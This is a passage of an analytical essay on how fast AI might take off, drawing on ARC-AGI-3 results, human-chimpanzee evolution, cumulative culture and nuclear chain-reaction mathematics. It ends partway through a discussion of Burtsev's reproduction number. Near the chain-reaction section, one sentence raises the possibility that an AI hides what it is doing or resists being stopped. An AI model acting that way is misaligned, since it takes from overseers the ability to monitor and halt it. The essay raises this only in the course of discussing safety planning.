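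### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark from the organisation ARC Prize, seem at first to show a very large jump. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player must discover by experiment how each game works and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, but the best models scored under 1 percent when ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

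The score depends heavily on the software around the model. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. An adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this September model scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with the adapted one. With the reasoning setting switched off, the model still scored 96.7 percent with the adapted setup.

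Many people compared the 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in July. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the older model used the standard setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI reported that a newer interface and two extra settings were enough to raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score above that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which ARC Prize lists at 30 percent.

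On the standard setup, OpenAI's models went from under 1 percent in March to 7.8 in July, 62.7 in September and 70.3 in November. The last figure comes from the ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The score rose at least about eightfold in the four months to July, and eightfold again in the next two. This growth was extremely fast and speeding up, but it had begun before the famous result. That autumn, the Epoch Capabilities Index rose somewhat above its earlier trend but made no comparable leap.

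The games also produce something like a threshold. ARC Prize found a "more binary-like pattern", in which a model that works out a game's rules usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won. ARC Prize's results list 19 scores from July to 20 November 2026. Ten are about 10 percent or less, seven are above 70 percent, and two are in between. Some of the highest scores come from adapted setups, which widens the gap.

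ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what the best models can do, but did not consider the model artificial general intelligence. Even the AI sceptic Marcus (2026) thought it looked like a genuine advance in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, though he asked how robust the new ability was. For safety, the difference between the two setups may matter more than the difference between the models. Better software for carrying reasoning forward added 37 points without further training, so a developer who tests a model in a poor setup could seriously underestimate its abilities.

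### From mathematics to AI research

The record in mathematics is longer, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel treats it as a preview of AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they began to solve open research problems, and that autumn an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics.

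No single score covers this whole history, so nobody can say how far progress departed from a trend. But a proof has many steps, and one false step can ruin it, so small gains in reliability can suddenly let a model prove much harder theorems.

Mathematicians also benefit from being able to check proofs, often by computer. An AI that finds a correct proof in only 1 percent of attempts has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one in 300 independent attempts, and the checker can discard the failures. An AI accountant that got 1 percent of its tax returns right would be useless, because its clients could not tell which ones were right. AI therefore becomes useful much sooner in work that is easy to check.

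Patel thinks AI research is work of this kind. Companies want methods that train better models, and they can test a method by experiment. He argues that many advances come from persistence and from combining known ideas. One of his examples is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Researchers published it in 2017, but Patel says a friend thinks they could have invented it two years earlier. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks progress would then speed up enough to bring superintelligence by 2030.

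The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that AI has automated proofs but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those talents. He adds that mathematicians value new concepts more than long lists of settled conjectures, whereas an AI company mostly wants whatever works. Patel's answer is good if steady improvement of known methods is enough, but weaker if further progress needs a new idea as important as the transformer.

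*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) replies to a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like the progress Patel had described. Patel agrees that current models are worse than people at almost everything. His forecast depends on AI becoming good at AI research in particular, which would then improve models generally. He imagines as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

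Cindy Wu made the more technical objection that researchers have to define a measure before AI can improve it. They also need data and practice tasks that don't let a model raise its score without gaining the intended ability. She considers this most of the work of building general AI. Patel proposed several measures, including a model's loss on text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. He also described a study he had run with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, on progress in the first stage of training between 2019 and 2026. They found that better data explained more of this progress than better network designs did. The data had improved mainly through filtering and model-generated text, and Patel argued that machine learning researchers do this work without expertise in other fields.

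His answer on data is stronger than his answer on measures. ARC-AGI-3 tests the mastery of unfamiliar games that he proposes, but one model's score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent when its setup changed. Loss on unseen text is precise and hard to dispute, but researchers have never been able to tell from its smooth fall which abilities would come next. Checking results is also much more expensive in AI research than in mathematics, because a method that helps a small model may fail in a large one, and a company can find out only by paying for a large training run. In 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method, and they achieved only a small part of the gain from a recent human one, so AI had not yet made the progress in AI research that it had made in mathematics.

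## The gap between humans and chimpanzees

Nobody has yet seen a machine go from narrow skills to full general intelligence. Evolution, however, has produced one generally intelligent species, and many people who expect a threshold in AI reason from that case. Bensinger gave it as his reason for expecting AI to break with the usual pattern of gradual invention. Yudkowsky and Soares set out the argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book. It has roughly five steps:

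1. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same parts, and the main difference is that human brains are three or four times larger.
2. The two species' achievements differ enormously. People have travelled to the Moon, and chimpanzees crack nuts with stones.
3. This gap opened quickly by the standards of evolution, although brains grew only a little at a time.
4. A modest, gradual increase in whatever makes a brain intelligent can therefore carry a species across a threshold.
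5. The same may happen to AI, and nobody knows how far away the threshold is.

A factor of three or four is small in AI. OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-3 had 175 billion, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. By that estimate, the largest models grew about a thousandfold in four years. This makes the argument more worrying, because companies routinely make increases as large as the one from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. But a thousandfold increase contains five or six such steps, and none of them set off rapid self-improvement.

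### What differs in the brain

Counts of neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain, broadly support the claim about size.

| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 8 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| African elephant | 251 billion | 5.6 billion |

People have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees overall, but only twice as many in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that people use for language and planning, among other things. Elephants have more neurons than either species, but 97 percent of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The whole-brain figures come from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives the cortical figures for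 the elephant and the apes, and *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives the human one.

Biologists have found little in the human brain that other great apes' brains lack. Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, reports that the human cortex has the same layers as that of other great apes, and the same types of cell in the same proportions. But human neurons branch more, and each has about four times as many spines, the small swellings where it receives signals from other neurons. Because humans also have twice as many neurons, they have about eight times as many connections. Connections are the nearest thing in a brain to an AI model's parameters, so eight may be a fairer figure to compare with AI than three or four. An eightfold increase is still well within the range of increases AI companies have made from one model to the next.

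Yudkowsky and Soares allow for one other difference, a more developed prefrontal cortex, the front part of the cortex, which is important for planning. But this difference is doubtful, because the region holds only 7.6 percent of the neurons in the human cortex, close to the 8 percent in comparable areas of a mouse's. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, which reports these figures, proposes that the most likely explanation for human ability is simply the very large number of neurons.

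Neuron count or brain size alone is unlikely to explain the gap. One study reviewed in *The uniqueness of the human brain* found that the number of neurons in the human cortex varied from 7.2 to 14.4 billion from person to person. The lowest figure is below the estimate for a chimpanzee, although different counting methods make such comparisons rough. *Homo floresiensis*, a human species about a metre tall, lived on an Indonesian island until around 50,000 years ago. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, this species had a brain of only about 430 cubic centimetres, similar to a great ape's, yet made sophisticated tools. How a brain is wired and what it learns must therefore also matter a great deal.

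### When the gap opened

The human and chimpanzee lines split from a common ancestor about six or seven million years ago. The earliest members of the human line had brains of around 350 millilitres, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, and the average for *Homo sapiens* reached 1,499 millilitres towards the end of the Old Stone Age.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe this growth as slow and steady, but researchers disagree about that. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues found that brains grew mainly within species, and faster in more recent ones (*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, 2024). Gingerich found a more uneven pattern, in which brains hardly changed between 3.2 and 2 million years ago, grew for half a million years, and then stayed much the same until a second period of growth began about 700,000 years ago (*Pattern and rate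 in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, 2022). Neither study describes a sudden jump in brain size.

Human achievements followed a different timetable. For hundreds of thousands of years, people made stone handaxes that changed very little. *The acheulean handaxe* notes that tools began to change much faster once handaxes disappeared, 300,000 to 200,000 years ago. One explanation is that the brain gained a new capacity, such as better working memory, which some date to about 100,000 years ago. A change at that date would not easily explain why several signs of modern behaviour appeared in Africa 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, vanished, and later came back. A small group can easily lose a technique when the people who know it die, but a new capacity in the brain should not disappear for thousands of years.

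The human brain has shrunk somewhat since its peak size, over the same period that people went from stone-tipped spears to spacecraft. Most of the gap between what humans and chimpanzees can do therefore opened up without any further brain growth. A biologist comparing the two species 100,000 years ago would have seen a real difference, but no sign that one of them would soon dominate the planet. The third step of the argument is correct that the change was quick, but it was mostly a change in what people knew, which the comparison of brains leaves out.

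### Toddlers and apes

If people simply had more general intelligence than apes, they should outperform apes by a similar margin on every kind of problem. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not been to school. The physical tests covered space, quantities and causes, while the social tests covered learning from others, communicating, and understanding what others see or want.

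| Test | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tests** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tests** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Understanding what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
| Pointing to the cup with the reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

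The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tests as a whole, and far worse with the stick. They did about twice as well on the social tests. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning what their group knows. Children use these skills to learn everything else, including the mathematics and engineering that make adults look much more intelligent than apes.

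About two thirds of the difference between the children's and chimpanzees' average social scores comes from learning by demonstration, which the researchers tested with just three problems. The children also did better on most of the tests of cause and effect, and Herrmann and colleagues concede that the special human skill may be a broader ability to understand invisible causes, including other people's thoughts.

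Other scientists doubt that such comparisons are fair. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* lists studies that found children ahead of apes, and reports that all of them tested the apes in cages and the children outside them. The groups also differed in age and preparation. Some of these objections apply to Herrmann's experiment, in which the children had a parent in the room and the chimpanzees were on average ten years old. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like the apes despite having far fewer cortical neurons. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens also did about as well as apes. Either the tests miss much of what a larger brain is good for, or a larger brain adds less than one would expect.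 Herrmann's experiment is decent evidence that young children are unusually good at learning from others. It cannot establish that culture explains the whole adult gap, since a child's brain also keeps developing for many years after age two.

### Knowledge that builds up

Culture in the broad sense is common among animals. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, write that researchers now largely agree that all great apes have it, and instead debate which kinds of social learning set people apart. Cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what it has learned, seems special to people. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* compares it to a ratchet, a wheel that turns only one way. People keep an improvement and build the next one on top of it, until they have skills that no one could have invented alone. The first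 signs of this, such as stone points glued to wooden shafts, date from between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, according to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*.

The line between people and apes has become less sharp here too. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) found that chimpanzees could learn from others a skill they had failed to work out for themselves, which is one of the abilities a ratchet needs. *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees* describes the remaining differences as ones of mechanism (people copy more exactly) and scale (people experiment and spread new ideas more often).

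Small differences in copying can have large effects. The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes this point in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, drawing on work by the biologists Lewis and Laland. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the first faulty copy comes on average at learner number

1 ÷ (1 − p).

With p at 90 percent, that is the tenth learner, at 95 percent the twentieth, and at 99 percent the hundredth. A species that gets slightly better at copying can therefore keep a skill for twice as long, which leaves twice as much time for someone to improve it. One reader of Ngo's post objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so a species would gain lasting skills one by one rather than all together. That would make the rise more gradual, though skills that depend on one another would still tend to arrive in groups.

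The cultural explanation therefore involves a different threshold, which people may have crossed when they began to pass on knowledge faster than they lost it. Brains still mattered, because people needed brains good enough to copy others well, and culture may in turn have changed those brains. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* describes experiments in which learning to make stone tools altered the structure of modern people's brains. It suggests that toolmaking, language and the brain each helped the others develop.

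### What evolution selected for

Christiano draws a different lesson from the same history in *Takeoff speeds*, arguing that the ancestors of chimpanzees were bad at technology because natural selection hardly favored skill at it. A chimpanzee born slightly better at teaching would help the young apes around it but gain almost nothing itself, and selection acts mainly on individuals. Simple changes that would have made apes far better at building up knowledge could therefore go unused for millions of years. When conditions changed and selection began to favor those skills, progress looked sudden.

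AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems and constantly test for usefulness. If a simple change would make an AI much better at science, they have a strong incentive to look for it now. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly steadily, so that an AI at the stage corresponding to a chimpanzee would already be doing valuable work. He suggested in an interview that a mind no smarter than a crow's might outcompete people at science and engineering if it were designed for those tasks. This is a reason to expect warning signs, but it isn't very reassuring, because AI could transform the world well before it matched people's general abilities.

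Ngo called this the "changing selection pressures" argument and thought it plausible but far from conclusive. It depends on two claims. He gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. If the two are independent, there is only a 15 percent chance that both are true. Ngo still moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he considered the subject speculative and knew he had covered only a small part of it.

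He is unsure why chimpanzees lack anything like language. He thinks there is a 45 percent chance that the main reason is the one Christiano gives, that evolution did not directly select for such skills. He gives 40 percent to the idea that advanced cultural skills are of little use until a species is nearly human in other respects, and 15 percent to the idea that they are too complex for a species to acquire before then. In either of the last two cases, even a breeder who wanted clever apes would have seen little progress for a long time and then a great deal.

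Rohin Shah defended Christiano with a hypothetical example. A physics student who turns to abstract algebra after years of mathematical practice will learn it unusually fast. Anyone who tracked only the student's algebra would see a sudden leap, even though the student had been improving steadily at physics. Similarly, evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction, and culture came late as a by-product. Shah and Ngo disagreed about what would happen if someone bred monkeys for their progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected this progress to be much smoother than it was for humans, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it would be about as abrupt.

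Ngo's case about developers is easier to check against history. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in *Perceptrons* (1969), and neural networks now underlie every leading model. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. If developers choose training tasks that leave out something important, training can miss it just as evolution did.

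Growth in compute could make the jump in progress larger when such an oversight is corrected. Suppose a method works better the more compute it has. Researchers who find it early get a modest gain, but if they find it ten years later, they can apply it at once on far larger computers and get a much larger gain in a single step. Ngo thinks most new ideas in AI now work better with more compute, though he says he is very uncertain. If new ideas instead substituted for compute, its steady growth would make progress smoother.

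Christiano's argument has become stronger in one respect since the two men wrote. Many more people now work on AI, with far more money, so a simple and powerful idea is less likely to go unnoticed for decades. But a jump could still happen if one group solved a problem that the whole field had known about and failed to solve for years.

### Learning that dies with the learner

Pope (2023) makes a more radical objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, arguing that human evolution has no bearing on AI at all. He is responding to Soares, who uses "sharp left turn" to mean a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas and its safety training fails to keep up.

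Pope compares evolution with learning. Evolution makes one small change to a species' genes per generation, while each animal's brain changes constantly as it learns. If a brain makes two adjustments a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation. In most species, nearly all of that learning disappears when the animal dies, but humans began to pass some of it on by teaching their children. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the shared culture, culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than evolution.

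The leap therefore came from using an enormous amount of learning that had previously been lost. Pope sees no comparable waste in AI, because companies put most of their compute into one large model and keep what it learns, rather than deleting the result of billions of training steps and keeping only a slight change to the design. They usually train each new model from scratch, but it uses so much more compute that reusing the old work would add little. If each model uses ten times the compute of the one before, all the earlier models together used only about 11 percent as much as the newest.

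His numbers are rough, because nobody knows how an adjustment in a brain compares with a change in a gene, but his conclusion would hold even if they were far off. He argues persuasively that AI companies have no untapped reserve a billion times larger than what they already use. His claim that evolution is therefore no evidence at all is harder to accept. A model in use today works through millions of problems with its parameters fixed, and most of what it works out is lost unless someone saves it as notes or training data. This is a little like the situation of animals before culture. Far less is lost with AI, because companies train new models on such material, but a good method for learning continually from experience could still produce a large gain.

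Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible. AI could contribute to AI research, and progress could speed up sharply around the time it contributes more than people do. Or an AI could seek out its own training data, for instance by running and analysing biological experiments much faster than human scientists can. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and easier to study in advance, because researchers can already experiment with weak versions of both.

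### An AI that has read everything

Human ancestors had to develop the ability to learn from others when there was little to learn. Better learners therefore had only a slight advantage, but culture could not grow without them. This may be why cumulative culture took so long to start and then grew so fast. If cumulative culture was the threshold for humans, AI was past it from the start. Language models don't face the same problem, because from the beginning of training they have access to a large share of everything people have written and are rewarded for using it.

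In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI had some knowledge of both from the start. But they reply that AI may lack something else that people always had. Their main candidates are long-term memory and the ability to keep learning. General intelligence may also need many abilities at once, each good enough, so an AI could be superhuman in several and still achieve little until it had the last one. AI that can build better AI might create another threshold, one with no parallel in human evolution.

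Results on ARC-AGI-3 offer some support for the idea about memory, because GPT-6 Astra did far better once the software around it preserved its earlier reasoning. The model must already have had the other abilities the games required. But the games were small, and the change did not suddenly make the model better at everything.

The reply also limits what the chimpanzee argument can prove. If the missing ingredient for AI is different from the one that mattered for people, we cannot learn from human evolution what it is, how near it is, or whether it exists. Human history is then one example of a mind-like system crossing a threshold, which is a reason to take the possibility seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares do not need much more than that. They say their case against building superintelligence holds even if AI improves slowly, and they use thresholds mainly to argue that people should act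 early. They write that waiting until AI is slightly better than everyone at everything would be like watching early humans make fire and asking to be woken when they were halfway to the Moon.

### How wide is the human range?

The comparison with animals has also led people to expect AI to pass through the human range very quickly. Yudkowsky argues that the gap in intelligence between a mouse and a chimpanzee is vastly larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein. An AI that took ten years to get from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee might then go from the level of an average person to Einstein's in a day.

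Alexander found this convincing until he saw data Grace had collected on chess, as he explains in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. One of several explanations he considered is that humans are so far above other animals that even the differences among humans are large. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that gained points at a constant rate and took five years to match the chimpanzee would then need nearly fifty more years to match Einstein.

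This would give people a long time to prepare. But Alexander also inferred that if evolution could add so much intelligence in so short a time, intelligence must be easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compared it to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen.

AI has since progressed much faster in mathematics than it did in chess. Models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, covering most of the human range in two years. That is much longer than a day but much shorter than fifty years. The width of the human range is therefore a poor predictor by itself of how long AI will take to cross it, because the rate of progress varies so much between fields and periods.

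### Is general intelligence all-or-nothing?

Some thinkers believe that people and chimpanzees differ in kind, because a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it. The physicist David Deutsch defends a version of this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He points out that some systems become universal in one jump. Roman numerals become unwieldy for large numbers, but ten digits and a rule about their position are enough to write any whole number. A computer with a few basic operations can run any program, given enough time and memory. The mathematician John von Neumann suspected a similar threshold of complexity for machines that build other machines. Deutsch thinks that people are universal in the sense that they can, in principle, understand anything that has an explanation.

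If he is right, a threshold separates chimpanzees from all people, but the same argument counts against a second threshold above human-level thought. A machine could think faster and remember more than people, but it could not grasp a kind of explanation that people could never understand. Its speed and memory could still make it very dangerous.

The AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis applies this binary view to AI. He believes that a system below the line needs trial and error or some other outside feedback whenever it meets something new. A system above the line can form its own abstract ideas and build on them, which lets it make progress in a field nobody has taught it. It no longer needs outside feedback at every step, and each advance can help it make the next. He thinks existing scientific data may already contain enough information for many discoveries people have missed, so such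 a system could advance faster than experiments normally allow.

Shah accepts that universality may be binary but doubts that this matters much. A system might become universal when its learned methods become general enough, and that generality could increase smoothly, giving plenty of warning. Shah also expects many feedback loops to exist before AI becomes universal, such as AI that helps human researchers build better AI. He sees no clear reason why the feedback loop that universality would start should be much more powerful than those, and thought it plausible that the language models of the time were already universal without anyone having noticed.

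Ruthenis and Shah also discussed how to tell whether a system had crossed the threshold. One test would be to train an AI only on what people knew up to a certain date and see whether it made later discoveries. Ruthenis objected that discoveries from the first few years after that date might only require combining known ideas, which a model that has read everything can do without real originality. Discoveries from the eighty years after it would require originality, but most people could not make them either, and he thought an AI that could would already be a threat to human survival. Shah suggested removing a single field, such as the study of how hard problems are for computers, from the training data and then giving the AI the questions that had led people to create that field.

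AI's mathematical results in 2026 are a problem for Ruthenis's position. A system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, without escaping human control. He could answer that the system only combined known ideas, and Patel's account of such work as persistence and recombination would support him. But if so, an AI below the threshold can do far more than the binary view suggested, possibly including most of the research needed to build its successor.

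## Chain reactions and the critical point

Suppose an AI that lacked general intelligence could still do most of the research needed to build a better AI. Each improvement would then lead to others, and the outcome would depend heavily on how many. Nuclear physicists worked out the mathematics of chain reactions before and during the Second World War, and people who expect a critical point in AI have often borrowed it.

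### The neutron multiplication factor

When an atom of uranium-235 splits, it releases energy and usually two or three neutrons. Some of these neutrons escape from the uranium, and impurities absorb others. The rest split more uranium atoms, which release a new generation of neutrons. The neutron multiplication factor, k, is the size of one generation divided by the size of the one before. The University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor* calls a reaction subcritical if k is below 1, critical if k is exactly 1 and supercritical if k is above 1.

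If k is 0.9, one neutron leads on average to 0.9 neutrons in the next generation, 0.81 in the one after, and so on. Counting the original neutron, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k).

This comes to 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Once k reaches 1, the sum has no limit. The next table shows the size of later generations relative to the starting one.

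| k | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 | Total from one neutron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | practically 0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no limit |
| 1.01 | 1.10 | 2.7 | 21,000 | no limit |

Adding uranium makes the pile larger, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes and k rises a little. When k passes 1, the outcome changes because each generation of neutrons more than replaces itself. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that a supercritical reaction does not involve "superneutrons"; the neutrons are the same as before.

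The table also shows that the threshold is sharp only if the process runs for many generations. After ten generations, a k of 0.99 and a k of 1.01 give similar results. After a thousand, the results differ by a factor of nearly 500 million.

### From ideas to improvements

Turing (1950) applied this arithmetic to minds in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He was considering an objection by Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. Turing compared an idea put into such a machine to a neutron entering a pile below critical size, where the disturbance dies away. He thought most human minds were subcritical too, producing on average less than one idea in reply to each idea presented to them, but that a few were supercritical and might turn one idea into a whole theory. He then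 asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?"

Turing called such passages "recitations tending to produce belief" and did not offer this one as proof. His question was also narrower than the modern one, because a machine could produce an endless stream of ideas without any of them leading to a better machine.

Yudkowsky (2008) gave the modern version during his debate with Hanson. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* retells the story of Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's team built it from layers of graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago and started it on 2 December 1942. With 57 layers in place, k reached 1.0006. Yudkowsky wrote that there was "one hell of a big difference" between that figure and 0.9994. Someone who assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56 could have caused a disaster.

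Yudkowsky called the comparison with AI inexact. Neutrons do the same thing in every generation, but a programmer cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. A self-improving AI would therefore have to keep inventing new improvements. He did not expect its progress to follow a smooth curve that anyone could calculate. But if improvements regularly led to more improvements, an observer could still ask what the average multiplication factor was.

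One reader replied that the story supported Hanson's view better, because Fermi had made a precise prediction from a well-tested theory, and Hanson was also reasoning from a theory when he called a sudden takeoff unlikely. Another answered that Hanson's theory was only a rough line fitted to a few historical events, though Yudkowsky had no mathematical model either. The second reader's assessment seems fair. The pile shows that a smooth change can have an abrupt result, which few people would dispute, but not whether AI research has a multiplication factor close to 1.

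Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different lesson in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another online supplement to their book. They argue that Fermi avoided disaster because he understood the physics in advance, and that nobody understands AI nearly as well. They concede that even good physicists can be wrong. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test was about three times as powerful as its designers expected, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react.

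They also stress that the project had few of the usual safety measures. That is true of paperwork, inspectors and concrete walls, but the team did take practical precautions. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), the pile had an automatic safety rod and an emergency rod on a rope, which a physicist stood ready to cut with an axe. Three more people waited above the pile with a solution of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. The team could choose these measures only because they knew what would stop the reaction.

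### Warning signs

Fermi's team could tell when the pile was approaching the critical point. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the growing pile each night. Neutrons made the foil radioactive, and the next day the team measured its radioactivity.

| Layers | Foil reading (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ reading |
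|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | keeps rising | none |

If the materials had been only just good enough to sustain a reaction in an infinitely large pile, the reading would have grown in proportion to the square of the radius, and the last column would have stayed constant. Instead it fell towards zero, where the reading would have no limit. Fermi placed this point at about the 56th layer. A straight line through the values for 45 and 51 layers reaches zero just after layer 54, so even this crude forecast would have been less than two layers too early, which is an error on the safe side.

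The team had also built thirty smaller experimental piles. On the day of the test, they pulled the last control rod out in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off, as Fermi had predicted. Then he announced that the next step would make it climb without levelling off.

AI research has no equally good instrument, because discoveries differ too much to be counted like neutrons. The closest equivalent might be a measure of how much progress follows from a single human contribution. If each improvement leads AI to make 0.5 more on average, one human idea results in 2 improvements in total, counting the idea itself. At 0.9, it results in 10. As a company approached the critical point, its researchers would therefore see each of their ideas lead to many more improvements by AI without their help.

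That signal would be hard to isolate, because AI companies also keep adding chips, money and staff, which speed up progress too. The steps may also be too large. Fermi could add one layer and measure again, but a new AI model might raise the factor from 0.8 to 1.2 with no readings in between.

### Delays and fuel

Most neutrons emerge the instant an atom splits, but a few come later. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the U.S. government's official report on the bomb project, says that some appear more than a second after fission, which makes a pile much easier to control. If every neutron had emerged at once and a generation had lasted a thousandth of a second, a k of 1.0006 would have doubled the reaction in just over a second. Fermi found that, with the delayed neutrons, the reaction doubled about once a minute. An operator could keep it steady by occasionally moving a rod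 one or two centimetres by hand.

Delayed neutrons make up about 0.65 percent of the total, so this protection ends once k is about 0.65 percent above 1. The immediate neutrons can then sustain the reaction by themselves, and it grows too fast for anyone to intervene. Chicago Pile-1 went less than a tenth of the way from the critical point to this second threshold.

In AI, much of the delay comes from training and testing a new model, which can take months. But some improvements don't need a new model, such as the better software that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. If such changes could sustain self-improvement by themselves, each round might take days. Nobody has shown that they could, but a safety plan that relies on slow training should allow for the possibility. Cadmium can stop the reaction in any pile, but an AI might hide what it was doing or resist being stopped, and the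 plan should allow for that too.

Every chain reaction eventually runs out of fuel. AI research could likewise run out of useful ideas, or of the chips and electricity to test them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* that such a limit may be much too high to help, since a supernova is deadly even though it cannot become infinitely hot. They are right that a limit is no comfort by itself, but they do not establish that the limit for AI is high. No one can calculate how many ideas are left to discover in AI the way physicists can calculate how much energy a kilogram of uranium contains.

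AI improvement would also go through far fewer generations than a chain reaction. A company that took six months over each round of improvement would complete only ten rounds in five years. With a factor of 0.9, the last round would be about two fifths as large as the first, and with a factor of 1.1 it would be 2.4 times as large. That difference is important, but it is far smaller than the difference between a warm pile of bricks and an explosion. For AI to change as abruptly as a pile does, the factor would have to rise well above 1 or the rounds would have to become much shorter.

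### Burtsev's reproduction number

The factor in AI research would also change as AI improved. Better AI might be more useful for research, but the remaining problems would probably be harder. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds both effects into a mathematical model of the whole research process, including its human researchers. He measures AI's research ability by how cheaply it can do a fixed set of tasks. His reproduction number is

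R = (c × a) ÷ s.

Here a is the percentage by which research would speed up if AI's research ability improved by 1 percent and nothing got in the way. A fraction c of that speedup survives testing, review and training to reach the next system. The same 1 percent improvement also makes further progress s percent harder. R is therefore the surviving speedup divided by the increase in difficulty.

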